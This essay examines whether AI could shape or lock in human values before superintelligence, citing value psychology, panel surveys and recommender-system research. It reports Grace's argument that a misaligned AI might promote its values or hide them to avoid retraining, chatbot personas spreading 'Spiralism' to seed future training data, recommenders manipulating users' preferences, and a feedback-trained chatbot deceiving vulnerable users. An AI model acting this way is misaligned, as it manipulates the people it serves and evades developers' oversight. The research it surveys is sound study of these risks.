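# Whether AI could shape human values before superintelligence, and how value change could be evaluated

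## What do shaping, capture and lock-in of values mean?

Values are what people treat as important across many situations, such as honesty, security, success and the welfare of others. Parents, schools, churches, advertisers and governments have long tried to influence them. Some writers argue that AI systems could now permanently shift people's values in the systems' favour, before any AI is capable of taking over the world. Is that plausible? And how could anyone tell a good change of values from a bad one if AI systems had already influenced the people judging it?

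The post *Partial value takeover without world takeover* argues that an AI with only a small chance of seizing total control may do better by shifting the world's values partway towards its own, so attempts to change human values could come early. An AI could also change people's values without scheming to. A recommender system chooses the posts, videos or products each person sees in order to maximise an objective set by its designers, such as clicks or minutes watched. If certain changes in its users raise that quantity, the system may come to produce them.

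"Before" refers to two events that dominate writing about AI risk, superintelligence and an intelligence explosion. The claim that AI could shape human values does not depend on either event. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI improving AI.

### Values, preferences, beliefs and attitudes

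*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes a dilemma in which someone, here called Mira, is offered a better-paid job in another city, but her partner would rather stay. Mira believes that the job pays a fifth more and that her partner would struggle to find work there. These are claims about the world, and she may be wrong about them. She dislikes the other city, which is an attitude, meaning a judgement of one thing. On balance she would rather decline the job than accept it, which is a preference, meaning a ranking of two options.

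Her values are more general. Mira cares about getting ahead and about being loyal to the people close to her, and both will matter again when she decides whether to work weekends or lend her brother money. *Basic Human Values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles. Most people care about most of these values to some degree, but they differ in their value priorities, the relative weight they give to each.

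Suppose Mira discusses the decision with a chatbot and then takes the job. The chatbot may have told her about vacancies in her partner's line of work, changing a belief and therefore her preference, but not her values. Or the conversation may have focused on her career and changed her values, so that she gave advancement more weight in this decision and in later ones. An observer who saw only her choice could not tell which had happened. Records of what people click and buy have the same limitation as evidence about values.

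Rahman and colleagues also distinguish a person's broad hierarchy of values, which usually shifts over years, from the priorities active during a single judgement, which respond to context and can change within minutes.

### Schwartz's circle and how researchers measure a shift

Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, calls Schwartz's theory the most widely used account of values in psychology. Schwartz derives ten basic values from people's biological needs, the demands of social interaction and the survival of groups. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict. For example, seeking success for oneself is compatible with seeking power but tends to get in the way of helping others. The values fall into four groups, which form two opposed pairs.

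| Group | Basic values | Opposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close by), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

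Hedonism, the tenth value, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. In 18 countries, local researchers added items they thought the survey lacked, but the analysis revealed no further basic value. A later version divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. Rahman and colleagues also divide it into two halves, a "personal focus" made up of openness to change and self-enhancement, and a "social focus" made up of the other two groups. Mira's dilemma is between values in different halves.

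Researchers usually measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of fictitious people, such as someone who thinks it important to be very successful, and rate how similar each one is to themselves. Researchers often then subtract each respondent's average from all their scores, which removes a general tendency to agree and leaves their relative priorities. The circle offers a check on the results, because in a real shift neighbouring values should move together and opposing values should move in opposite directions. Steinert cites studies in which tradition and security gained importance while hedonism lost it. The paper *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid to late adolescence*, co-written by Anat Bardi, followed 465 high-school students for three years and found that changes in the 19 values mirrored the circle. Subtracting the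 average creates some of the opposition, since the adjusted scores cannot all rise together, but it does not by itself determine which ones fall.

Researchers commonly express a shift as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. A d of about 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Rahman and colleagues found that people who had just discussed a dilemma with a chatbot scored 0.31 to 0.43 points further toward personal focus than people who had read a fixed text. The standard deviation was roughly 0.84 points, so d was 0.37 to 0.51. At a d of 0.5, if scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 69% of the other group. Effect size doesn't measure how long a shift lasts, and in this experiment the difference had shrunk to near zero by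 the next task.

Questionnaires of this kind also measure how important a value is to someone better than they measure what that person means by it. Steinert cites the psychologist Gregory Maio's point that two people can both endorse honesty and mean different things by it. If Mira's idea of honesty narrowed from "never mislead anyone" to "never state a falsehood", her values would have changed in a way that matters, but she might well give the same answers as before.

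### Three degrees of effect

Value shaping, the broadest of the three terms, is any effect a system has on what people value, whether intended or not, good or bad, brief or permanent. A chatbot that makes Mira slightly more career-minded for a few hours has shaped her values, and so has a video feed whose wildlife films turn a teenager into a conservationist. Evidence that AI shapes values is therefore not enough to show that it does harm.

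Value capture is a lasting change in people's values that serves a system's objective and that they can no longer easily reverse. A change must meet all three conditions to count. Emigration often changes people's values permanently, but the change serves no system's objective. A craving for likes serves a social network's objective, but it isn't capture if it disappears a week after the user deletes the app. A language app that is scored on daily use may leave someone with a lasting love of Italian novels, which serves the app's objective, but she can still quit the app and keep reading the novels, or lose interest in both. Most of the worry is about whether people can reverse the change, which is also the hardest condition to test. A person may be quite able to change back but see no reason to, because she now judges the matter by her new values.

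In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the phrase more narrowly, for cases where someone adopts a ready-made and usually simplified value, such as a fitness tracker's step count, and lets it dominate their reasoning without adapting it to their own life. His definition does not require the change to serve a system or be hard to undo.

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values stays dominant across a whole society for a very long time and is almost impossible to change. Widespread capture need not lead to lock-in, because captured users die, their children form their own values, and rival products push users towards different values. Lock-in can also happen without capture, since a regime that could hold power indefinitely might entrench the values its members already had. Most arguments about lock-in and powerful AI describe something closer to this second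 case.

### The case that values can change

Shaping, capture and lock-in matter only if values can change, and growing up is everyday evidence that they do. Children lack views on marriage, pacifism or property that they will hold firmly at forty. Even if the adult's values lay dormant in the child, they were fixed only if the child could not have developed different ones. A girl who hates violence may become a pacifist, or she may come to believe in a strong state with a monopoly on force because it keeps violence down. Which view she reaches depends partly on what she reads and whom she meets.

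Adults are in a similar position more often than they notice. Many people are unsure what they think about the moral status of animals or of people not yet born, and settling the question can mean extending an old value or acquiring a new one. Others hold a value that is too vague to decide a particular case. New technology creates more of these cases. Reliable contraception, for example, raised questions about sex, marriage and the position of women that earlier generations had not faced in that form. People have finite minds, so they could not have held the answers in advance.

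Deeper changes can come from what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which alter what a person cares about in ways they could not properly have imagined beforehand. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who deliberately try to change their own values, such as a newcomer to fine cooking who cannot yet taste what is good about it but hopes to learn. Such people want their values to change, so stability cannot be the test of a good outcome. Whether a particular change came about legitimately is a separate question.

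Steinert describes psychological research on police recruits, students and Polish migrants to Britain whose values adapted to their new lives, with the largest changes among the migrants. According to Schwartz, people tend to give more importance to values they can easily pursue and less to those their circumstances block. Workers with more freedom in their jobs, for example, come to value self-direction more. Power and security are exceptions, because they gain importance when they are scarce. If the same mechanism operates online, software could shift people's priorities by making some rewards easy to get, without any argument. This is a conjecture, since Schwartz's examples come from work and economic hardship.

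Long-running surveys have measured how much people's values change over time. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and compared how each person ranked nine values at the start and the end. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. It was lowest among Millennials, at 0.48, and highest among baby-boomers, at 0.64. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two long German panels and found that values were still developing up to about age 40, contrary to the common view that they settle in early adulthood.

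### The case that deep values stay put

Two arguments point the other way, and the first is statistical. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) compares a model in which people keep updating their views with one in which their answers vary around a fixed baseline. Much survey data fits the fixed-baseline model well. The Dutch panel also hints at this. People's scores on a given value correlated at about 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve, so most of the apparent instability was there within a year, which looks more like noise and passing mood than steady drift.

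In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues examined 609 survey items on attitudes, beliefs, values and practices from five countries and found that lasting change in adults was common but generally small. They cite the sociologist Philipp Lersch's estimate that adults change by about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that rate, an adult would need nearly three decades to change by an amount that counts as a "small" effect on a typical item. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations* covers 25 adult samples and also reports moderate to high stability, even through life-changing transitions. Large political upheavals sometimes have little effect on values too. Steinert notes that researchers found no significant effect in Central and Eastern Europe five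 or six years after the communist regimes fell.

This is good evidence that adult values have a lot of inertia, and anyone who predicts rapid capture has to explain what would overcome it. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do, because the panels tracked people in ordinary life and did not isolate the effect of any system optimising to change its users. The panels also suggest that young people's values are easier to change.

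The other argument is philosophical, and no survey could settle it. On this view, apparent changes in values are only changes in beliefs, or in surface tastes that serve deeper, constant ends. For example, a man who loses interest in a yellow box when he learns it holds no chocolates still likes chocolate. In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker applied this view even to fashion and addiction. They explained changing fashions by a stable desire for social distinction, which requires new clothes each time the old ones become common. They attributed heroin addiction to a stable demand for euphoria that becomes harder to satisfy as the user takes more of the drug.

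Looking for fixed values behind changes in behavior is a useful discipline, since people can behave oddly without their values having changed. As a general theory, it explains too much. Whatever a person comes to care about, one can posit some higher end, such as pleasure, that was there all along, but that end will not predict whether she takes up poetry or jazz. The theory also fits poorly with cases where the cause is known. Heroin acts on the brain, and if preferences are states of the brain, there is little reason to assume that the deepest ones are immune. These objections do not rule out the more modest claim that some values, such as the wish not to go hungry, are much harder to change than others. That claim is compatible with values being malleable.

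Which view is right affects how we can judge a system's influence. If a feed or chatbot can change only Mira's beliefs, it can still do great damage through misinformation or distraction, but we can judge that damage against a fixed standard, which is what she would have chosen, given her values, with accurate facts. If it can also change her values, that standard may shift too. Correcting her facts would then leave the change in her values in place, and asking whether she is satisfied would rely on values the system had helped to form.

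## Why expect AI to shape values before superintelligence?

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People's values are malleable.
2. Systems that optimise for what people do already reach billions of them.
3. Changing people's values a little takes far less capability than taking over the world.
4. Some of the changes last.
5. AI could therefore shape human values substantially before any AI is able to take over the world.

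All four premises are at least partly empirical. Companies can count how many people use a feed or a chatbot, and researchers can measure whether people's values change and whether they change back. The comparison of capabilities is harder to test because nobody has seen an AI take over the world, so it depends partly on judgement about what a takeover would require. The conclusion is only that early shaping could happen. Whether it is likely depends on how strong the effects are and how long they operate before superintelligence.

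### How well the premises hold up

Panel surveys support the view that people's values can change, though lasting changes in adults are mostly small. *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, published by the AI researcher Katja Grace in April 2024, relies on a weaker claim. Its examples of change include fashions for little moustaches, opera and cushions that look like cats, and it allows that people may have kept the same deep values throughout. Most of these are tastes, not values in the sense used here. An AI could make cat cushions fashionable without changing how much anyone cares about honesty or power. The claim that AI could change what people value is therefore most secure for tastes, where the stakes are lowest, and evidence about fashions does little to support a worry about people's broader priorities.

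The reach of these systems is easier to establish. In the podcast interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), the head of OpenAI said that 10% of the world used ChatGPT each week and guessed that the share might be 30% a year later. Recommender feeds clearly optimise for user behaviour. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) says that early recommender systems optimised for clicks, views and likes, and that platforms later moved to long-term retention, which they treated as a sign of user satisfaction.

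Chatbots fit the premise less well. Altman argued that people trust ChatGPT because they pay for it and it at least tries to give them the best answer, whereas a search engine earns money from adverts placed above its results. He also expected OpenAI to try advertising at some point. But a chatbot could influence values without optimising for engagement. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes "implicit value transmission", in which users take a model's answers as neutral information and absorb the judgements built into them about what counts as a good outcome. The premise could therefore drop the word "optimise" and still support the argument.

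In an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) judged that events in 2025 had proved him right. The case for expecting AI to shape values before superintelligence doesn't depend on that judgment, because songwriters, preachers and advertisers change what people want with ordinary human abilities, while a takeover would require overcoming governments and armies. Software can also test versions of a message on a very large number of people and quickly identify which one worked, which earlier propagandists couldn't do.

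Altman's interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried. He said that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". His experience is a good reason not to assume that a clever enough argument will convert anyone. It is weaker evidence against small average shifts across a large population, which can occur even if most people barely change. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled trials in which language models were at least as persuasive as humans, but those trials measured people's stated positions, which can change without any change in values.

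The weakest premise is that changes in values persist. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured after a chatbot conversation had almost vanished by the next task. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists "value & goal drift" among risks that emerge or grow over extended use, so tests of a single session could miss it. In longer studies, it is hard to separate cause from effect. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a user who becomes more isolated while relying on an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led to the use, or both. They present the mechanisms they borrow from social media as hypotheses to investigate, and do not assume that repeated use of AI is harmful.

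The sooner superintelligence arrives, the stronger AI's influence must be to change values much before then. At the rate of lasting change mentioned earlier, even a "small" shift in adults takes nearly three decades. To produce one in three years, AI would have to change people nearly ten times as fast as ordinary life does. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could therefore accept all four premises and still doubt that values will have changed much by then. Young people might be an exception, because their values are less settled.

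### An AI that promotes its own values

The premises don't specify who, if anyone, is trying to change people's values. In Grace's version, it is an AI with unusual values that is not capable enough to take over the world. Grace thinks this AI would usually do better to promote its values now than to hide them until it can take over, which is what writers on AI risk often expect it to do. It could make videos, coin slang or, if it talks to billions of people every day, quietly take its values for granted.

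Her argument compares expected shares of the future. Suppose an AI has a one in ten thousand chance of taking over the world if it hides and waits, but an even chance of bringing a thousandth of the future into line with its values if it promotes them openly. Waiting gives it an expected share of 0.01%, and open promotion gives it 0.05%, five times as much. The numbers are invented, but they show why an AI may value a poor chance of total victory less than a good chance of a little influence.

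The calculation assumes that the AI values a thousandth of the future a thousandth as much as all of it, and that its share lasts. On the second assumption, Grace writes that a faction with 1% of the world might eventually lose everything, but if someone is going to end up with everything, it might be that faction. She is unsure whether its chance is above or below 1%. For comparison, in population genetics' simplest model of random drift, a gene variant with a 1% share and no advantage has exactly a 1% chance of eventually replacing all the others. Values would have a better chance than that if they spread unusually well, and a worse one if a hostile majority suppressed them.

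The main difficulty with Grace's comparison between an AI and a person with odd tastes is that the AI could be suppressed. A blogger can announce a passion for red stripes at little risk, but an AI that did so would give its developer a reason to retrain or withdraw it, which is why people expected misaligned systems to hide. Subtler methods, such as implying that elites already share the AI's values, reduce that risk. But they also weaken Grace's conclusion that AIs promoting their values would be much more visible than ones lying in wait, and that we should expect less scheming. An AI could also promote its values discreetly while waiting for a better opportunity.

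How bad this would be depends on how much the AI wants. Grace's example is an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X. If a few flags and logos would satisfy it, people would lose very little, but if it wanted everyone to spend all their time making stripes, the result would be a disaster. She thinks at worst people could lose everything of value before AI comes close to taking over. She also allows that the change could be positive-sum. If an AI gradually changed the symbols people use to satisfy some obscure urge, people could still communicate and the AI would get what it wanted. She calls the argument "just a thought" and says she has not worked it through in much depth.

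Some evidence suggests that AI could influence people in the way she describes. She suggested, among other things, that an AI could coin a slang word and use it until people picked it up. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno report that vocabulary associated with language models has measurably entered academic writing and podcasts. There is no evidence that an AI spread those words deliberately, and adopting a chatbot's vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean adopting its values.

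Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes a closer match. Lopez examined hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and elsewhere whose owners believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, most often ChatGPT 4o. The pattern began spreading quickly in April 2025. Users posted manifestos written by the personas, and prompts designed to call up similar personas in other people's chats. Many users campaigned for AI rights. Much of the material promoted "Spiralism", a quasi-religious set of ideas about spirals, recursion and consciousness that the personas seem largely to have invented. The stated purpose of many manifestos was to get Spiralism into the training data of later models.

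Lopez writes that it is still unclear what exactly was going on in this case, which looks like an AI openly promoting unusual values. Lopez adds that many cases were fairly benign and that parasitism need not be intentional. Some personas opposed Spiralism, apparently because their users did, so part of the pattern may be chatbots reflecting people's interests back at them. Users' earlier interests faded from their accounts, but by then the AI was writing most of the posts, so the accounts are a poor record of what the users cared about. Heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were among the strongest predictors of who became involved, so generalising to everyone else is risky. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, notes that the talk of parasites had so far been mostly descriptive and considers what it would predict.

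The spread of Spiralism also gives some support to Grace's claim about visibility. When users posted the material in ordinary forums, it was conspicuous enough that moderators quickly shut it down.

### People who use AI to promote theirs

People could use AI to shape values even if it has no aims of its own. Political campaigns already test messages on sample audiences and target them by age or region. More capable AI could work out which appeal suits which person, or hold the conversation itself. A company that had trained a chatbot to keep people talking could retrain it to promote a cause. A weaker model could read a conversation between two people and advise one of them on how to persuade the other. These uses all exist in some form and don't require general intelligence.

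Movements might use such tools most heavily on their own members. Few people would ask a machine to give them strange new goals, but many would accept help becoming more faithful to their existing beliefs. Large movements would have more money and data to improve their tools, so the world might end up with fewer and more uniform ideologies. Or the number of ideologies could stay the same while each became harder to leave. In either case, debate between people with different ideologies would get worse.

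A moderate forecast is enough to make this a concern. Persuasion tools will probably improve gradually, and people will improve their defences too, as they have with spam and older kinds of advertising. Societies may then become modestly worse at reasoning together, which would still matter if it made them slower to notice and deal with other dangers. More extreme outcomes are harder to rule out if AI capabilities grow quickly while societies adapt slowly.

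People choose the aims here, and the main danger is that some of them gain power over others or that everyone becomes worse at cooperating. Calling this an AI takeover would therefore be misleading. The label would fit better if a group kept using a tool on itself until its members could no longer judge the goals the tool had given them.

Competition limits how strange the values spread by AI persuasion could be. The values that attract people after a change in technology will probably resemble those that attracted them before, because the audience is still human. A campaign to fill the world with paperclips would lose to one that appealed to family or nation. This is a good reason to doubt that persuasion tools would spread arbitrary values. But values that spread easily need not be good, and technology may change faster than societies can learn which ideas do well under the new conditions.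 AI could also make people better at checking claims and thinking through arguments, and the outcome would then depend on whether these skills improve faster than AI's ability to persuade.

Some of the people with the most influence work at AI companies. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that an AI's character, such as how obedient, honest or altruistic it is, will have a large effect on society and on how well the future goes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed that only a few people, even at the leading companies, are primarily responsible for that character. He expects most of its near-term impact to come through larger issues such as concentration of power and how people reflect on big decisions. Even if the designers don't want to change anyone's values, they have to decide whether an assistant challenges a user who is about to make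 a rash choice, and their decision will affect millions of people.

### Systems that spread values nobody chose

Values may also spread without anyone promoting them. A search engine that ranks pages by popularity, or a feed that ranks posts by the attention they hold, shows people what is apparently important, even though the ranking isn't based on any view of what matters in life. In one version of the argument, these rankings favour what sells and surround people with messages about consumption and personal advantage, so society is already locking in self-interest, long before general AI. Later AI systems would then inherit the same outlook.

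The claim about incentives is reasonable. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* points out that even frameworks meant to serve users' long-term interests mostly measure what matters to the platform, and that optimising for retention can worsen problems such as addiction. It is less clear that rankings must favour selfishness, since religious sermons and charity appeals can also be popular. A company that ranks by popularity or viewing time has still made a judgement about what to promote, even if it calls the result neutral.

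The inference from heavy exposure to lock-in is much weaker. By 2022, about five billion people used the internet, spending an average of around seven hours a day online. Those hours include work and messages to friends, so they overstate the time people spent with ranked content. Even an accurate figure would measure only how much opportunity ranking systems had to influence people.

One possible psychological mechanism is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. But liking a food or an image is very different from valuing success more than other people's welfare. Exposure can also have the opposite effect, as when people who see opposing political views become more attached to their own. Even a proven shift towards self-interest would not establish lock-in, because the shift might be reversible. Those who make this argument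 usually call for reform, which makes sense only if the shift can still be reversed.

A better test would use the structure of values described earlier, because counting hours online can't show whether feeds change values or whether the change lasts. If feeds make people more self-interested, heavy users should come to value power and achievement more, and benevolence and universalism less, compared with similar people who use feeds less. If the change lasts, the difference should also remain after people quit.

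In the 2025 interview, Altman described how chatbots could influence people unintentionally. He said most thinking about AI safety concerns either bad people using AI or a misaligned AI taking over deliberately. He found a third possibility scarier, that models "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to one model that keeps learning from them, he said, it might subtly convince them all of something without intending to. Cowen replied that people are hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped that was right.

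The important feature of his scenario is that one system talks to everyone. A single model with a consistent slant would push everyone the same way, whereas the effects of many influences pushing in different directions would mostly cancel out across society. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry about this kind of convergence, but they don't think it is inevitable. It depends on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how far each assistant adapts to its user and how often people act on the advice. They stress that evidence of people handing decisions over to AI is still uneven.

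In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes more dramatic possibilities. He thinks "normal business incentives" could be enough to harm people even if no AI deliberately attacked them and no state used AI to oppress them. He asks whether AIs might invent a religion and convert millions, or tell people what to do and say at every moment, leaving them with good lives but little freedom. He sees early hints in cases of AI psychosis and in romantic relationships with chatbots. But his main scenarios involve billions of AIs much smarter than humans at everything, so they give little reason to expect substantial shaping before superintelligence.

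Personal assistants might also shape values by keeping them as they are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models the two-way influence between assistants and their users. People are more likely to trust an assistant that closely matches their values, and that trust gives it more power to shape them. By anchoring someone to her current values, the assistant might prevent the kinds of experience that often change values. A questionnaire she filled in before and after using it would show no effect, so researchers would have to compare her with similar people who had no such assistant and whose values had changed.

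## How does optimising for behaviour change what people want?

A system can change what people want without anyone intending it. Suppose a video feed optimised for clicks learns that teenagers who watch one clip about weight loss tend to watch another. It shows more of these clips, and some viewers become more interested in their weight. They then click on more of the clips, so the feed shows even more of them in response to an interest it helped create.

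### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists worried about this problem long before feeds existed. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, Oskar Morgenstern thought that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Later scholars replied that a forecast can come true if it allows for its own effect. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts, or prevent it, as when an app reports a clear road and drivers fill it.

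*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also mentions recommendations, which "shape preferences and thus consumption". When behaviour shifts in response to a model, developers usually retrain the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, retraining settles on a model that is optimal for the data it helps to produce. One condition is that small changes to the model have only small effects on behaviour.

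A numerical version of one of their examples shows what this could mean for a feed. Suppose a group of users would click on political videos 70% of the time if left alone, and the feed ranks videos higher when it predicts more clicks. Suppose also that the real click rate rises by two points for every ten points by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A model trained on the original data predicts 70%, which raises the rate to 74%. After retraining, it predicts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the real rate both settle at 75%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, and its latest data don't show that it caused five of those 75 points.

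Now suppose the designers instead choose the model with the lowest average squared error after release. That model predicts 83%. The real rate reaches only about 77%, so the prediction is too high. But the prediction has also made users' behaviour more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, so the average error is slightly lower than with a prediction of 75%.

More recent results suggest that accuracy and stability are easy to achieve. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a proof by Farina and Perdomo that many ordinary learning methods reach a stable mixture of models no matter how people respond to the predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, even when the predictions influence them, but that these accurate predictions are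 often undesirable. A feed's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't changed its users.

How much a company can gain by steering people depends on how far it can move them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any of its available actions would cause:

*P* = maximum over actions of the average over users of dist(*z*, *z′*)

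Here *z* is a user's current data, such as the hours she spends watching one genre, *z′* is what the data would be if the firm took the action, and "dist" is the distance between the two. A firm with little performative power can do no better than learn from existing data, while a firm with a lot can steer people towards behaviour it prefers. It can do this without a theory of its users by running A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups and compare what happens. No theory is needed because the results already include each version's effect on behaviour.

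In Hardt and colleagues' models, personalisation increases a firm's power and competition reduces it, to zero in one case with two interchangeable firms. Their real-world example is a study in which moving a search advert from the second slot to the first raised clicks by 21%. This shows power over clicks but doesn't show that anyone came to want something new, and they caution that power and harm are different. But the data in the definition of *P* could also be answers to a values questionnaire, in which case *P* would measure power over values.

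### Side effects and incentives

A myopic system optimises only the user's next response, while a long-horizon system optimises the total of many later responses. Both can change people, but only the long-horizon system has a direct incentive to, because changing people can raise that total.

Suppose a feed makes two recommendations, choosing between topics A and B each time. The user clicks on A with probability 0.5. She clicks on B with probability 0.4 the first time she sees it and 0.9 the second time. A myopic system maximises clicks one round at a time, so it picks A twice, for a total of 1.0 expected clicks. A planner compares whole sequences and picks B twice, because that gives 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 expected clicks, while showing one of each gives 0.9. Showing B first slightly lowers the chance of a click in that round, but it makes the user like B more in the next. The objective therefore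 creates an influence incentive, meaning that the system can score higher by changing the user.

The planner doesn't need to give the future much weight. If a click in the second round counts for only 0.3 of a click in the first, showing B twice still scores higher, by 0.67 to 0.65. B doesn't have to be bad for the user either. The calculation would be the same whether B was chamber music or online gambling, because the score includes only her clicks, not how she has changed.

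A myopic system can produce the same result by accident. If it tries B once at random, her probability of clicking on B rises to 0.9, and the system will choose B from then on. But accidental effects depend on chance and on what content is available, and they may be small or differ in direction. A system with an influence incentive selects for changes that raise its score, and a more capable system will find more of them.

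Making each system myopic may not remove the incentive either. Suppose engineers build a hundred slightly different myopic feeds, count each feed's clicks across both rounds and keep the one with the most. A feed that happens to favour B will win. The selection process therefore rewards changing what users want, even though none of the feeds plans ahead.

### What the early simulations found

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this possibility. In one experiment, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Defecting raised the current round's reward by half a point but lowered the next round's by a full point. The program's objective was to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should have defected, and programs trained in the simplest way did. Cooperation became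 much more common, especially in large populations, when the researchers added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Although the scoring had not changed, the outer loop revealed an incentive to cooperate that the simpler training had hidden.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service in which a top story always made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top stories used the service less. Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner, and their readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems could not exploit the incentive. The simulation shows that the choice of training method can affect how much readers change, but it can't show how easily real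 readers change, because the influence was built into it. One remedy, moving programs between environments so that they could not benefit from their own earlier actions, worked in the simple games but failed in the news service.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a system that did plan ahead. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They coined the term "user tampering" for when such a system manipulates people's opinions to increase later engagement. To decide whether a system does this, they ask whether it would have learned to make the same recommendations if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

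Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Drawing on research into polarisation, they assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side would make partisan users keener on their own side. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of a session working out a user's leanings. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session, it showed them the left-wing articles they now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't use either approach on centrists because it could not polarise them.

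A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for ten rounds and then stayed with the most successful source, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this concerning, because the learner kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though the strategy earned few extra clicks. The result is also mildly reassuring, because if the same is true of real feeds, a company could stop tampering without losing many clicks.

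*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared planning and myopic recommenders on simulated users, who gradually adopted whichever preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. The planner drove most users towards one small region of possible preferences, and the myopic system did the same to a lesser degree. The planner scored 7.49 for engagement and the myopic system 5.71. Judged by the users' initial preferences, however, the same recommendations scored −0.08 for the planner and 1.99 for the myopic system. Penalising the planner for shifting preferences reduced its engagement score to 5.28 but raised its initial-preference score to 6.21.

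Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which planning would lead to manipulation, and they say that not every real setting will be like this. The "preferences" in their model are tendencies to choose one item over another at a given moment. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. These simulations therefore show how an algorithm could better meet its objective by changing someone's taste in content, but not that it could change how much that person cares about security or other people's welfare.

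### Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Developers have traditionally trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but they are increasingly interested in learning from users directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained chatbot and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such replies, it learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and behaved properly with the rest.

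One of their tests closely resembles the two-round example. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, she enjoys it and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to get better ratings later by leaving out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues accept that this setup is unrealistic, and language models played all the users. But their 2% result suggests that the problem could appear even if a company had few such users.

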